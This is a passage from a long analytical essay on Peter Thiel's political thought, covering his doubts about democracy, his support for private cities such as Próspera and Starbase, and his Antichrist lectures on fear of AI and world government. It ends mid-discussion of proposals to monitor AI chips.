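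In his reply Thiel called the remark a "commonplace statistical observation" about the gender gap. The remark fits the history badly. In the 1950s American women were more likely than men to vote Republican, and the present gap, with women leaning Democratic, has been a regular feature of presidential elections only since 1980. In the first decade after women gained the vote nationally, the country elected three Republican presidents in a row, and Congress cut the top income tax rate from 73 percent to 25 percent. Thiel has some support from the economists John Lott and Lawrence Kenny, who found in 1999 that state governments grew after women gained the vote. But their finding supports a modest claim about spending, not the claim that women's votes made capitalism and democracy incompatible.

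Most of the objections in the magazine were about whether escape was possible. Brian Doherty, an editor at the libertarian magazine Reason, pointed out that ordinary persuasion had already brought lower taxes, medical marijuana in some states, and an end to old controls on trucking and airlines. He also doubted that a tiny free settlement would survive unless many outsiders tolerated such places, which would take more persuasion. Dan Greenberg, an Arkansas state legislator, told libertarians to run for office. Friedman answered that this was hopeless in a country where at least 85 percent of people weren't libertarians.

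Jason Sorens, who founded a movement to settle libertarians in New Hampshire, was sympathetic to the project but raised the most damaging problem. He argued that a settlement that exported drugs would bring "swift and overwhelming retribution" from the United States, so its leaders would have to ban some things that harmed nobody. Because the first settlers would probably be the most rebellious people around, he thought the leaders should avoid running the place democratically. The settlers would then live under restrictions imposed from outside, with no vote on them, so they would not have escaped politics.

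### *The Straussian Moment*

Two years before that essay, in *The Straussian Moment* (2007), Thiel described a thinker who believed that nobody can opt out of politics. He also asked how the September 11 attacks had changed Western political thought. The attackers weren't poor. Many had degrees, and Osama bin Laden had inherited a fortune. Thiel concluded that it was a mistake to assume that people mainly want prosperity and will be peaceful once they have it.

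Thiel traces the assumption to the wars of religion. Europeans couldn't agree on God or the good life, and after 1648 they gradually stopped trying. The philosopher John Locke turned this truce into a theory in which people leave each other's beliefs alone and pursue property, and Thiel thinks the United States is largely Locke's creation. In his view, this arrangement was good until someone who still cared about questions of God and the good life attacked.

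He then considers three thinkers who might replace Locke. The first is Carl Schmitt, who held that politics consists of telling friends from enemies, and that people who refuse to do so help the other side. Thiel takes this view seriously but does not adopt it. He argues that if the West answered bin Laden's holy war with its own crusade, it would win only by giving up everything that distinguished it from bin Laden.

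Leo Strauss, a German-born political philosopher who taught in Chicago, looked for a more careful path. He believed that the great philosophers had hidden dangerous truths between the lines of their books to protect themselves and their cities, and that a society in mortal danger can't fix in advance what it will be willing to do. Thiel uses Strauss to argue that the American constitution is flawed because its checks and balances stop any single ambitious person from "reconstructing the old Republic". Ambitious people therefore learn that they can achieve little in politics. But Thiel says there are more ways to act than the legal system lists. He suggests that Echelon, an electronic eavesdropping network run by the United States and its allies, would be a better route to a peaceful American-led world than the debates of the United Nations.

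The last of the three is René Girard, a French literary theorist who taught at Stanford. Girard thought that people learn what to want by copying each other, which makes them rivals for the same things. He argued that early societies stopped the fighting by uniting against a single victim, the scapegoat, whom they later worshipped as a god, and that their myths hid the crime. Once people understand that the scapegoat was innocent, scapegoating no longer stops the fighting, and Thiel fears that nothing will then limit violence in an age of nuclear weapons. Thiel concludes that the West cannot return to the old religious politics or rely on the Enlightenment. He says a Christian statesman should choose peace "in every close case", but that there is no formula for deciding which cases are close.

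Critics disagree about how much of this Thiel believes. John Ganz, in his newsletter Unpopular Front, reads the essay as a kind of negotiation, in which two violent options make the third look moderate. The European Conservative finds it remarkable that an essay meant to show Girard's superiority has Strauss in the title. The passage about Echelon comes in the middle of the discussion of Strauss, and Thiel goes on to say that Strauss may have missed something fundamental, so the passage isn't quite a programme, though he never retracts it. By then he had co-founded Palantir, whose early investors included the CIA's venture fund, so he also had a business interest in intelligence work.

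Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* doubts that Girard's ideas caused Thiel's later politics. The doubt is reasonable, because Girard's theory about the danger of crowds uniting against a victim could just as easily have put Thiel off Donald Trump's rallies.

Thiel's 2007 and 2009 essays criticise democracy for nearly opposite faults. The 2007 essay argues that divided government can hardly do anything, while the 2009 essay argues that government does too much of what the crowd wants. Both could be true of different matters, since Congress may find it easier to add a benefit than to remove one. But the checks that frustrate ambitious founders also hinder majorities that would like to take people's property, which a libertarian would normally see as an advantage.

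### Fifty years of slow progress

Thiel has argued for years that technology has been losing its race with politics since about 1970. In *China, Globalization, Capitalism, Silicon Valley, Political Correctness, and Exceptionalism* (Thiel and Robinson, 2020), a published conversation, he makes one large exception, for software and the internet, and says that other fields are "regulated and difficult". He explains the causes at more length in The Spectator's *I've been allergic to AI for a long time* (2025). He says the atomic bomb made people afraid of where science was going, and from the 1970s they reacted by regulating it and slowing it down. He thinks environmentalism and a general dislike of risk made this worse.

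This helps his case against democracy because growth makes politics less bitter. When technology lets a society do more with less, everyone can gain. Without such technology, he told The Spectator, the choice is between runaway deficits and "extremely cruel rationing".

Thiel is right that something slowed. The economist Robert Gordon estimated that the part of American growth that comes from better methods, rather than from more workers or machines, ran at nearly 2 percent a year between 1920 and 1970, and at about a third of that rate from 1970 to 2014. Nuclear power is probably Thiel's best example, since American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978.

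The cause of the slowdown is much less certain. Gordon thinks that electricity, the combustion engine and modern plumbing were discoveries that could happen only once. A group of economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that it takes more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s. Governments have not regulated chip design the way they regulate drugs and reactors, so some of the slowdown seems to come from the problems getting harder.

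The dates are a bigger problem for Thiel's argument. He says that politics went wrong in 1920, but the next fifty years were the best in Gordon's figures. During those years women voted, the welfare state grew, and the federal government paid for the atomic bomb and the moon landings. Democracies also differ in how cautious they become. In 1974 an elected government in France began a nuclear programme that supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity by 1990. Thiel has good reason to complain about particular regulators, but the slowdown isn't evidence against elections.

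### The founder as king

Thiel taught a course on start-ups at Stanford in the spring of 2012. Blake Masters, then a law student, posted reconstructions of the lectures on his blog, at first without asking. The posts drew about 2.4 million page views, according to Fortune (2014), and became the basis for the best-selling business book *Zero to One*, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019).

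Thiel's main economic claim in *Zero to One* is that good companies escape competition. He writes that American airlines made 37 cents per passenger trip in 2012 because they competed their profits away, while Google kept 21 percent of its revenue as profit. He argues that a monopoly can plan for the distant future, which a firm struggling every month can't do, and that most real progress comes from firms that do something nobody else can. Libertarians usually defend markets because competition protects customers, so few would praise monopoly this warmly. Thiel says he means companies that invent something new, not ones that a government protects. This distinction doesn't settle how long an inventor's monopoly stays useful, and in December 2025 he told The Spectator that big technology companies were "maybe too powerful, too strong."

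Thiel set out his theory of founders in a lecture called "Founder as Victim, Founder as God". *Masters and Commander*, a profile of Masters, quotes him telling the class that "a startup is basically structured as a monarchy" and that nobody calls it one because "anything that's not democracy makes people uncomfortable." The quotations come from Masters's notes, so the wording may be partly Masters's. Thiel was drawing on Girard's theory that the first kings were victims whose execution the crowd had put off. He thought people treat founders similarly, giving them enormous power and credit but also blaming them when things go wrong. He told the students that no founder has absolute power, so the monarchy he describes is rather weaker than Yarvin's.

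One of Thiel's own observations also counts against one-person rule. *When Peter Thiel talks about Start-ups* (2014), a blogger's summary, quotes him as saying that co-founders "seem to get in a lot less trouble" than single founders. If he is right, even a start-up may do better when its leader shares power with an equal.

It is hard to say whether he meant any of this for countries. The Federalist (2014), a conservative site that liked the course, called it "a little unnerving" that he blurred the difference between founders of states and founders of companies. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, he agreed that raising individuals so high was dangerous, but said that a society that no longer allows unorthodox thought might be more so. His answer defends eccentric people but doesn't imply that anyone should obey them.

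### Which freedom?

The strongest part of Thiel's 2009 argument is its premise that libertarians are a small minority. Government has also grown, with federal spending rising from about 3 percent of the American economy in the late 1920s to well over 20 percent now. People who think freedom means a minimal state have good reason to expect elections to disappoint them.

But this shows a conflict between democracy and one strict idea of freedom that most people don't share. Teri Kanefield, a lawyer, makes this point in *Libertarians* and says she is surprised that Thiel took so long to notice the conflict. Her example is a factory owner who wants to pour toxins into the river. A rule against it limits the owner's freedom and protects everyone downstream, but libertarians who treat nearly all regulation as force tend to count only the limit on the owner.

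The 1920s, Thiel's chosen decade, look less free when other freedoms are counted. The federal government banned alcohol, southern states kept most Black citizens from voting, and in much of the country married women had fewer rights over property and work than their husbands. Sorens, in the same issue of Cato Unbound, called the end of segregation and the emancipation of women "immensely important 20th-century advances in freedom". Voters ended Prohibition in 1933 by electing delegates to state conventions that ratified its repeal.

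The rights that Thiel listed in his follow-up are also weak evidence for despair about democracy. He complained that Americans went to prison over very mild drugs, but three years later voters in Colorado and Washington legalised marijuana by referendum, and about half the states have now legalised it. He also complained of torture by the government. Voters had already elected a new president, Barack Obama, who ordered an end to the CIA's brutal interrogations in January 2009, two days after taking office. The bank bailouts support his argument better, since Congress passed them despite a great deal of public anger, though in that case the public agreed with him.

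One free democracy is enough to refute the claim that freedom and democracy are incompatible. The Cato Institute helps to publish an annual index that ranks countries by both personal and economic freedom. Switzerland, where citizens vote on national laws several times a year, has topped it in recent editions, and the rest of the top ten are also democracies. This doesn't prove that voting made them free. On economic freedom alone, Hong Kong and Singapore come first, which fits Thiel's argument better, and Friedman had called Hong Kong the best advertisement for free markets in 2009. But Hong Kong's residents had never been able to choose their government. After Beijing imposed a security law in 2020, they had no lawful way to remove the officials who enforced it, and the city's best-known opposition newspaper closed within a year.

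Thiel doesn't think getting rid of elections produces freedom. In the 2020 conversation he called China's system totalitarian and worried that face recognition might keep it going longer than anyone would like. His complaint against democracy doesn't settle what would be better, and a libertarian can accept it without leaving. In *Peter Thiel Is Mostly Right About the Problem*, Horovitz agrees with the diagnosis but argues for "staying and fighting."

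### From escape to Trump

Thiel has remained active in politics despite calling political persuasion a fool's errand in 2009. He supported Ron Paul's campaigns for the Republican presidential nomination in 2008 and 2012, according to Los Angeles Review of Books' *Zero to One by Blake Masters and Peter Thiel*. In 2016 he spoke for Trump at the Republican convention and gave more than a million dollars to help elect him. Chait (2016), in *Peter Thiel and the Authoritarian-Libertarian Alliance for Trump*, saw this as a more practical form of Thiel's 2009 beliefs. Daily Friend (2026), whose author shares Thiel's old commitment to individual freedom, describes a change from fleeing state power to taking it over.

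Thiel's stagnation argument explains his support for Trump better than his 2009 essay does. The Nation (2025) reports that Thiel saw Trump as a necessary gamble because he thought the stagnation would continue without a radical shake-up. If regulators are holding technology back, somebody has to win an election to change them, so the race between politics and technology that Thiel described in 2009 depends partly on Washington. That is coherent, but it gives up the claim that voting can't make things better. It also changes the purpose of the politics. Trump campaigned for tariffs and tighter immigration, and in 2025 he raised tariffs to their highest level since the 1930s. These are the kind of restrictions on trade and contract that the younger Thiel opposed as a libertarian.

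Thiel now seems less sure of both escape and politics. In October 2024 the Hoover Institution introduced him as staying out of politics that year. In June 2025 he told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he still broadly believed in the stagnation thesis, and that he went back and forth on politics because it was both important and toxic. He said he had hoped in 2016 that Trump would force the country to talk about stagnation, and admitted that this had been a fantasy. He also described telling Elon Musk during the 2024 campaign that he might leave the country if Trump lost, and Musk replying that there was nowhere to go. Thiel took this to mean that Musk had stopped believing in Mars as a political alternative, the role the 2009 essay had given to outer space.

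By December 2025 Thiel had reached a compromise. He told The Spectator that some problems have to go through politics, such as those involving the agencies that approve drugs and nuclear reactors, but that a lot of progress still happens without it. He said he would like more people to join right-wing politics, though he wasn't sure it was the best thing for most of them. Much of his recent public writing and speaking has been about a theory of the Antichrist, which Fortune (2026) follows from San Francisco to Rome.

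In the same interview, Thiel said that one of the healthy things about the United States is that its political, financial and technological capitals are in different places, which leaves people room to act independently. This is a good argument for dividing power, but it was odd for him to make it then, because Musk had spent the first months of that year in the White House and Thiel had largely funded the vice president's Senate campaign.

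## Private cities and territory run by companies

Several groups have tried to build the escape from politics that Thiel wanted in 2009, or something like one of Yarvin's company states. They have tried this at sea, in Honduras and in the United States. Their results give some evidence of how companies govern and whether residents can keep them in check by leaving.

### The case for new governments

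Patri Friedman's *Beyond Folk Activism* (2009), the Cato Unbound essay that opened the debate Thiel joined, treats government as an industry in which countries sell services to citizens. Friedman thinks this industry performs badly because it has little competition. New firms can hardly enter, because all the land is taken and a founder has to win a war, an election or a revolution. Customers can hardly switch, because moving abroad is expensive and usually means leaving friends and family. Firms in that position tend to exploit their customers instead of competing for them.

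On this view, arguing over policies is like complaining about a price while ignoring supply and demand. Friedman would make it cheap to start a government, so that small groups could try different rules and other people could see the results and move. He doesn't claim to know which rules are best, and he thinks they may differ between groups. His argument is more modest than Yarvin's and easier to defend, since it doesn't require companies to govern well. The Seasteading Institute, which Friedman co-founded, welcomed Yarvin's joint-stock state in a post as one option among many. It predicted that investors would run the settlements they paid for as companies, and that people who built their own would choose democracy, which it said should work better in small communities.

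Friedman proposed building at sea to make it easier to move between governments. Owners of a floating building could detach it and tow it to another town, changing governments while keeping their home. His argument is much weaker on land, where people who move have to give up their house and neighbours.

Balaji Srinivasan, the investor who called in 2013 for a society run by technology, proposed in 2022 forming a community before acquiring territory. His "network state" begins online, with a founder and a shared moral purpose. Its members learn to act together, buy scattered pieces of land around the world, and eventually ask existing states for diplomatic recognition. They publicly record their population, income and property on a blockchain, a shared record that no single member can rewrite. His example has 1.7 million members and about 136 square kilometres of land, slightly less than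 Liechtenstein.

Some of the communities Srinivasan imagines would need nobody's permission, such as one whose members give up sugar. But a community that wanted to use medicines American regulators hadn't approved would need a government to grant it an exemption. In 2024, Srinivasan opened a campus for people interested in these ideas in a hotel in Malaysia, where Malaysian law applies.

### Floating towns

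Thiel pledged $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute when it began in 2008, and gave more later. The non-profit promotes floating towns but has never governed one. Friedman admitted that existing states might interfere, but said that any serious reform carried this risk.

The law professor Ilya Somin replied, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Patri Friedman on “Seasteading” and the Supposed Failure of Libertarian Political Activism*, that earlier attempts to found new states had failed miserably. In 1972, for example, a Nevada property developer's group piled sand on a South Pacific reef and declared a republic, which Tonga took over within months. Somin also warned that governments could cite treaty law to suppress a libertarian state on the high seas.

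In 2019, Chad Elwartowski, an American bitcoin investor, and his Thai partner lived for a few weeks in a small floating cabin off Thailand, beyond its territorial waters. Thai officials said the cabin threatened the country's sovereignty, and the navy towed it away after the couple fled. Under the law of the sea, a coastal country controls artificial structures up to 200 nautical miles out, so a floating town close enough to shore for easy supply needs that country's consent. French Polynesia agreed in 2017 to study a floating settlement in its waters but let the agreement lapse after local opposition. By then Thiel had told The New York Times that floating towns weren't quite feasible to engineer.

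### Próspera

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the most developed of these projects. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) calls it Thiel's private city in its headline, which overstates his role. Erick Brimen, a Venezuelan-born businessman, runs the company behind it, Honduras Próspera Inc. Thiel backed Pronomos, an investment fund that Friedman started, and Pronomos invested in Próspera.

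Honduras first tried something similar in 2011, following a proposal by the economist Paul Romer for poor countries to host new cities whose rules a trusted foreign government would guarantee. Romer withdrew in 2012, complaining that officials had made a deal with private investors without telling the people who were supposed to oversee the project. The Supreme Court struck the law down that October. In December the Honduran Congress dismissed four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber, and in 2013 it passed a new version of the law, creating zones known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs.

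A ZEDE could set its own taxes, write its own business regulations and use its own courts. Honduran criminal law still applied, and a national committee approved the zone's rules and appointed the official in charge. Próspera's charter created a nine-member council, with five members elected and four appointed by the company. Because the council needs a two-thirds majority to make rules, the company's appointees can together block any rule. People who join sign a contract with the zone, much as residents would under Yarvin's proposal. Many never move there, since they can register a business online.

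The company's figures count firms and jobs, so it is hard to tell how many people live under its rules. Brimen said in *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal*, an article in La Prensa, that about 600 firms had registered at the peak and created about 3,500 jobs. If the numbers are right, that is a real achievement for a young zone on a small island. But villagers in neighboring Crawfish Rock had no vote on the zone, and they feared for their land because the 2013 law allowed the state to expropriate property for these zones. Próspera promised never to ask the state to do so.

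Congress repealed the zones' legal basis in 2022, under a new president, Xiomara Castro. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. The firms already there have kept operating, but Brimen says the repeal kept new ones away. In September 2026 the attorney general's office filed a criminal complaint for treason and usurping public functions against two people linked to the zone. According to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026), prosecutors allege that one of them had just sworn in the other to a post with powers over tax collection and public order. The company said it wasn't a party to the case, proposed talks, and promised more than $1 billion of investment if it reached an agreement with the government.

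The company has also taken Honduras to arbitration at a World Bank centre that hears investors' claims against states. El Periódico Honduras' *ZEDE Prospera presenta demanda millonaria contra el Estado de Honduras* (2022) reported a claim of up to $10.775 billion, about a third of the country's yearly output, if the investors lost everything. By autumn 2026, La Prensa put the possible cost at about $1.63 billion. The company says that a trade treaty between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic entitles American investors to a promise in a separate agreement with Kuwait, which would preserve their rights for at least 50 years.

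Honduras left the arbitration centre in August 2024, but leaving didn't stop the pending cases, according to La Prensa's *Conciliación, una opción para Honduras ante las demandas millonarias en el Ciadi* (2026). Honduras rejoined in August 2026 under Castro's successor, Nasry Asfura. An official from the attorney general's office said in La Prensa's *PGR* that the state did not intend to settle for the moment.

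Próspera's investors have a fair complaint, because they invested under a law that had been in force for years, and a country that can cancel such promises without compensation will struggle to attract investment. But the Supreme Court had already struck down the first version of the law, and Congress passed the second after removing judges, so anyone who checked could see that the promise was fragile. Juan Carlos Barrientos, a Honduran constitutional lawyer, told La Prensa that the investors have grounds to sue, but that they must prove their losses and that nobody has seized their property. If the company wins, Honduran taxpayers will pay, including the great majority who had no say in Próspera.

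### Praxis and the freedom cities

Praxis has drawn a lot of attention but has no territory. Dryden Brown, its chief executive, founded it with Charlie Callinan, and its backers include the same Thiel-backed fund, Data & Society reports. In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported $525 million in commitments, which are conditional promises that investors may never pay out.

The planned site for Praxis keeps changing. Architectural Record described a plan for a self-governing city somewhere in the Mediterranean by 2050. Brown then looked at Greenland, and in June 2025 he told Vanity Fair about a city called Atlas at Vandenberg, a US Space Force base in California. By that December, according to the encyclopedia article *Praxis (proposed city)*, he also wanted a city outside the United States where technology elites could go if American politics turned against them. In *I need a home for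 my digital nation*, Brown (2026) claimed a community of more than 150,000 people with a flag and an anthem. He was still looking at Greenland, but complained that it doesn't allow private ownership of land. Praxis is closest to Srinivasan's model, and its history suggests that recruiting members online is far easier than persuading a government to give them somewhere to live.

Trump promised in 2023 to build up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. Supporters, including people connected to Próspera, later lobbied for versions with exemptions from federal regulation. J. J. Anselmi warned in *Trump’s “Freedom Cities” Are a Devious Scam* (2025) that they would bring back company towns. None exists yet, and taz's *Idee von deregulierten Ministaaten* reports that no American law mentions them and that Trump seems to have last used the phrase during his campaign in 2023.

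### Starbase

Starbase, at the southern tip of Texas, is the launch site of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. It became a city in May 2025, when residents voted 212 to 6 to incorporate. Fox 7 Austin's *SpaceX's Starbase becomes official Texas city* put the population at fewer than 500, including about 120 children. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starbase on its way to becoming an official Texas city* counted 283 eligible voters, most of them believed to be Starbase workers. Voters elected a SpaceX vice president as mayor and two other SpaceX employees as commissioners.

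Starbase is legally an ordinary small Texas city with elections, taxes and ordinances. In *The New Corporate Enclaves* (2026), Brian Highsmith, a legal scholar at Harvard, reports that its commission let SpaceX put up gates that open only with a code. The city paid its first bills with a $1.5 million loan from SpaceX, which avoided the disclosure required for public debt. Highsmith also reports that in June 2025 the state legislature gave the city the power, previously held by the county, to close a highway and a public beach for launches. In early 2026 the commission voted to create a police force of about eight officers, subject to state approval, according to Blasting News' *Starbase, la città di SpaceX, avrà un corpo di polizia* (2026).

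In August 2026 Starbase was planning to annex about 7,100 acres, more than seven times its original area. A landowner, Barbara Buckner, asked how officials could support residents while working for SpaceX (Boise State Public Radio, *Elon Musk's Starbase wants to expand in south Texas*, 2026). A county commissioner said that the law clearly allowed the annexation and that the county couldn't stop it. In November, amid fears that a land deal between SpaceX and the state would include Boca Chica beach, the city said the beach wasn't part of it (Garcia, *Starbase says Boca Chica beach not part of potential land deal*, 2026).

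Buckner's question will get a practical test on 9 December, when the commission is due to hear SpaceX's request for a property tax break on a $24 billion data centre and power plant. Greenwood (2026) notes in *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives* that the mayor and one of the two commissioners still work for the company. Texas normally requires local officials to stay out of decisions about a business that pays them a large part of their income. The rule doesn't apply when a majority of the body has declared a similar conflict, so officials in a town led mostly by one company's employees can still take part. The city can waive only its own taxes, and the county would have to decide about its share separately.

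Starbase seems to contradict the Seasteading Institute's hope that small democracies would govern better. A few hundred voters can watch their officials closely, but if most of the voters work for one company, the officials have little reason to say no to that company.

### From Pullman to Starbase

George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, built a town for his workers outside Chicago in 1880. It had good brick houses, parks and a library, and the company owned all of it. When a reporter asked whether he would set up a city government, he said there was "little necessity of agitating the subject of its control" while one association owned the town.

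Highsmith argues that Pullman and other owners avoided forming a municipality because it would have had elections. They governed as landlords and employers instead. A worker who broke the rules or joined a union could lose his job and then his house, and the company could remove outsiders as trespassers. The US Supreme Court limited the power to remove outsiders in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). Police had arrested Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, for handing out religious leaflets in Chickasaw, a town owned by a shipbuilding company. The court held that people kept their freedom of speech and religion even where a company owned the streets.

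According to Highsmith, modern firms have found it more useful to control a government than to do without one. From 1967 Disney ran its land near Orlando through a special district, a local body with powers such as building roads and issuing bonds. Landowners elected the board with one vote per acre, so Disney chose it. C. J. Suglia points out in *Company Districts* that such districts answer only to the state government. In 2023, after Disney had criticised a state law on teaching about sexual orientation, the Florida legislature gave the governor the power to appoint the board. That was a poor reason to end Disney's control, whatever the district's merits, and any company that relies on a state's favour runs the same risk as Próspera.

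| Project | Main backers | Legal form | People living there | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating towns | Thiel, Friedman | Non-profit promoting the idea | None | Coastal states |
| Próspera | Brimen, Pronomos | Honduran special zone, void since 2024 | Few; many members are online | Honduran Congress and courts |
| Praxis | Brown, Pronomos | Private company, no territory | None | Any state that hosts it |
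| Starbase | SpaceX | Texas city | Under 500 in 2025 | Texas legislature, courts, federal regulators |
| Freedom cities | Trump, some investors | Proposal | None | Congress |

### Did the ability to leave discipline the owners?

Pullman's workers were free to leave, and cheaper housing was available nearby, but this did very little to restrain the company. Its tenants had a better chance of keeping their jobs during layoffs, so many workers stayed for fear of losing theirs. In the depression that began in 1893, the company cut wages by about a quarter without lowering rents, and still paid its usual dividend. The workers went on strike in May 1894, and the dispute spread across the railways until President Grover Cleveland sent in troops. The strike failed. Chicago had already annexed the area in 1889. The Illinois Supreme Court did much more to restrain the company than the workers' freedom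 to leave had done, ordering it in 1898 to sell its houses.

The coal towns of West Virginia are better evidence for Friedman's side. The economist Price Fishback studied the towns of the early twentieth century and found that miners moved often among hundreds of mines, and that company stores usually charged prices close to those of independent shops nearby. The ability to leave seems to have kept prices down, since families owned little and another mine was always hiring. It didn't protect miners' political freedom. Mine owners across the state refused to employ union members and evicted strikers' families, so a miner gained little by moving to another company town. Competition can give residents better rents and wages, which owners set separately, but may not protect them from a rule that all the owners want.

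Próspera also gives some support to Friedman's model. It had to compete for firms that could register almost anywhere, and it offered them low taxes and a choice of regulations. But those customers could leave easily because they had homes and courts elsewhere. The model leaves out neighbours such as the villagers of Crawfish Rock, who had neither a vote in Próspera nor an easy way to move. People who want to use the beach near Starbase are in much the same position.

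Highsmith finds that threatening to leave works far better for companies than for residents. By one estimate, American states and cities spend nearly $50 billion a year competing for businesses. Before choosing the Starbase site, Musk had Texas bid against Florida and Georgia, and Texas offered about $20 million and legal protection against noise complaints. In 2020 he threatened to move Tesla out of California when a county kept the company's factory closed during the pandemic, and the county gave way. This competition restrains governments, as Friedman wanted, but it does so in favour of whoever can move most easily, which is usually a large firm.

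None of these cases tests a sovereign corporation. Every company that governed anyone did so under a host state's law, and courts, legislatures or armies could overrule it. The good results can't be credited to company rule alone, because Próspera's members could still rely on Honduran criminal law and their own countries. The bad results don't settle the matter either. Yarvin wanted a state whose income depends on its residents, and he could say that SpaceX profits from rockets and needs to make Starbase attractive only to its staff. Testing his idea would require a government to give up its power to take the territory back. Honduras came closest, with a law meant to protect investors for decades, but its Congress repealed the law after nine years.

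## What Thiel and Yarvin say about AI and its regulation

Próspera and Starbase are inside larger states, so people who dislike how a company runs either place can go somewhere else. Since 2023 Thiel has lectured about a world government, which would leave people nowhere else to go. He calls it the Antichrist, after the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, takes power shortly before the end of the world, and he thinks fear of AI could help bring it about. Yarvin, by contrast, has written that AI poses no risk.

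### The Antichrist lectures

Thiel gave the best-documented version of the lectures in four closed sessions in San Francisco in September and October 2025, for the Christian non-profit ACTS 17 Collective. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) draws on recordings of all four. He then spoke in Paris in January 2026, in Rome in March, and in Nashville on four Mondays that autumn.

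Thiel's argument starts from his belief that the atom bomb made people afraid of science. *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026), a hostile account of the later Nashville lectures, reports him saying that a class of managers then grew up to handle the fear. He agrees that nuclear and biological weapons could destroy humanity, but he thinks frightened people will accept almost any ruler who promises to protect them. Because a dangerous invention could come from any country, he argues, that ruler would need power over every country and would have to stop science.

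Thiel takes the promise of "peace and safety" from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, which warns that people will be talking of it just before disaster strikes. He told the San Francisco audience that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". According to Lamb (2026), in *Peter Thiel’s secret lectures on Antichrist in Rome spark debate*, Thiel thinks the Antichrist could be a person or a system of global government that exploits fear of AI, climate change or nuclear war.

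Such a government would be hard to undo. People can flee an ordinary tyranny, and its rivals can defeat or outperform it, but a world state would have no rivals. Thiel told his third San Francisco audience that it would "turn the planet into a prison", with very high taxes. He added that without the Bible people would "never find it scary enough" to resist, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Hot Air's *Peter Thiel's Take on the Antichrist Is Interesting* (2025). He is therefore using the apocalypse to frighten the public, which he objects to when others do it.

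Thiel thinks parts of the system already exist, such as tax treaties, sanctions and financial surveillance. His examples include the Patriot Act, which widened American surveillance after the September 11 attacks, and SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for payments abroad. He complains that it has become "quite difficult to hide one's money". These financial controls are his strongest example, because a few governments and banks do enforce rules on people around the world who never voted for them. But the rules also help governments catch tax evaders and money launderers, and as a billionaire Thiel has more reason than most people to object to them.

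### The katechon

Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians says that something is holding the Antichrist back for now. Theologians call it the katechon, Paul's Greek word for "the one who restrains". A theologian writing for USC Dornsife points out that Paul never explains what it is. Carl Schmitt, the jurist whom Thiel discussed in *The Straussian Moment*, thought different powers had played this role at different times, and the Roman Empire was an early candidate. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*, Thiel described the katechon as a force that "holds back the totalitarian one-world state".

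Thiel's main candidate today for resisting a one-world state is the United States. In Nashville he argued that only America had the size and power to do it, because it combines fairly strong Christianity with strong technology, according to Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse*. But in San Francisco he had called America the natural candidate for both roles, "ground zero" of the one-world state as well as of the resistance to it. He has a point, since only a very strong country could start a world government or block one, and Washington runs much of the sanctions system he complains about.

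Thiel offers no way to tell which role America is playing at a given moment. He told UnHerd that the katechon is "purely defensive and hence somehow inadequate", and that it always risks becoming the thing it restrains. Schmitt illustrates the risk, since he believed that Hitler's Germany was holding back Bolshevism. Governments that think they are holding back the Antichrist can excuse nearly anything, and Thiel sometimes sounds tempted by this. He told the San Francisco audience that anti-communism once let people do "some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse", and he praised the CIA of that period for acting as a rogue agency.

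### The people he names

In San Francisco, Thiel called Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" and said they "argue for world government to stop science". Yudkowsky is an American writer who believes that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. Bostrom is a philosopher who studies threats to human survival, and Thunberg is a Swedish climate campaigner.

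This is close to true of one proposal by Bostrom and partly true of Yudkowsky, but it doesn't fit Thunberg, who wants governments to cut emissions faster. Thiel also leaves out that he gave more than a million dollars to the institute Yudkowsky founded to study the dangers of AI.

Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, reports on recordings that Politico obtained of the first two Nashville lectures. Thiel said that Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV both knew AI was unpopular and wanted to use that to become popular. He claimed the pope had taken up the issue to distract people from the sexual abuse of children by clergy. He also said that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives a lot of money to AI safety, had "brainwashed" many of the people working on AI.

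Thiel's charge against Pope Leo XIV doesn't fit the dates. *In Fourth Attack, Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV of Using AI*, from the pro-Leo newsletter Letters from Leo, reports that two days after his election in May 2025, Leo told the cardinals that AI was a priority. His first encyclical, a long formal teaching on AI, followed a year later. Obama had urged Democrats to prepare a plan for AI before the 2028 election, which is ordinary domestic politics.

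Thiel had made a more serious argument at the end of June 2026, at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado. The encyclical called for more international regulation of AI, and he said that some Americans might listen but China wouldn't, so it would slow only one side of the AI race. Antena 3's *Peter Thiel spune că Papa e „agent comunist chinez”* reports that he said, on that basis, that the pope was working for the Chinese communists, and the audience laughed.

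Thiel closed the Nashville series by saying that Donald Trump was probably not the Antichrist, but that a bad choice in 2028 could put the Antichrist in power, according to Qubit's *A világ egyik legbefolyásosabb techmilliárdosa szerint az Antikrisztus egy rossz amerikai elnök* (2026). This warning gives great importance to one election, although he wrote in 2009 that voting wouldn't make things better.

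### Would global limits on AI mean tyranny?

One good argument here does not depend on the Bible. If a single careless laboratory anywhere could build an AI that endangers everyone, a ban would have to work in every country, and somebody would have to check that countries were complying. The usual proposal is to monitor specialised chips, because training the most capable systems takes huge numbers of them in large data centres that are hard to hide.

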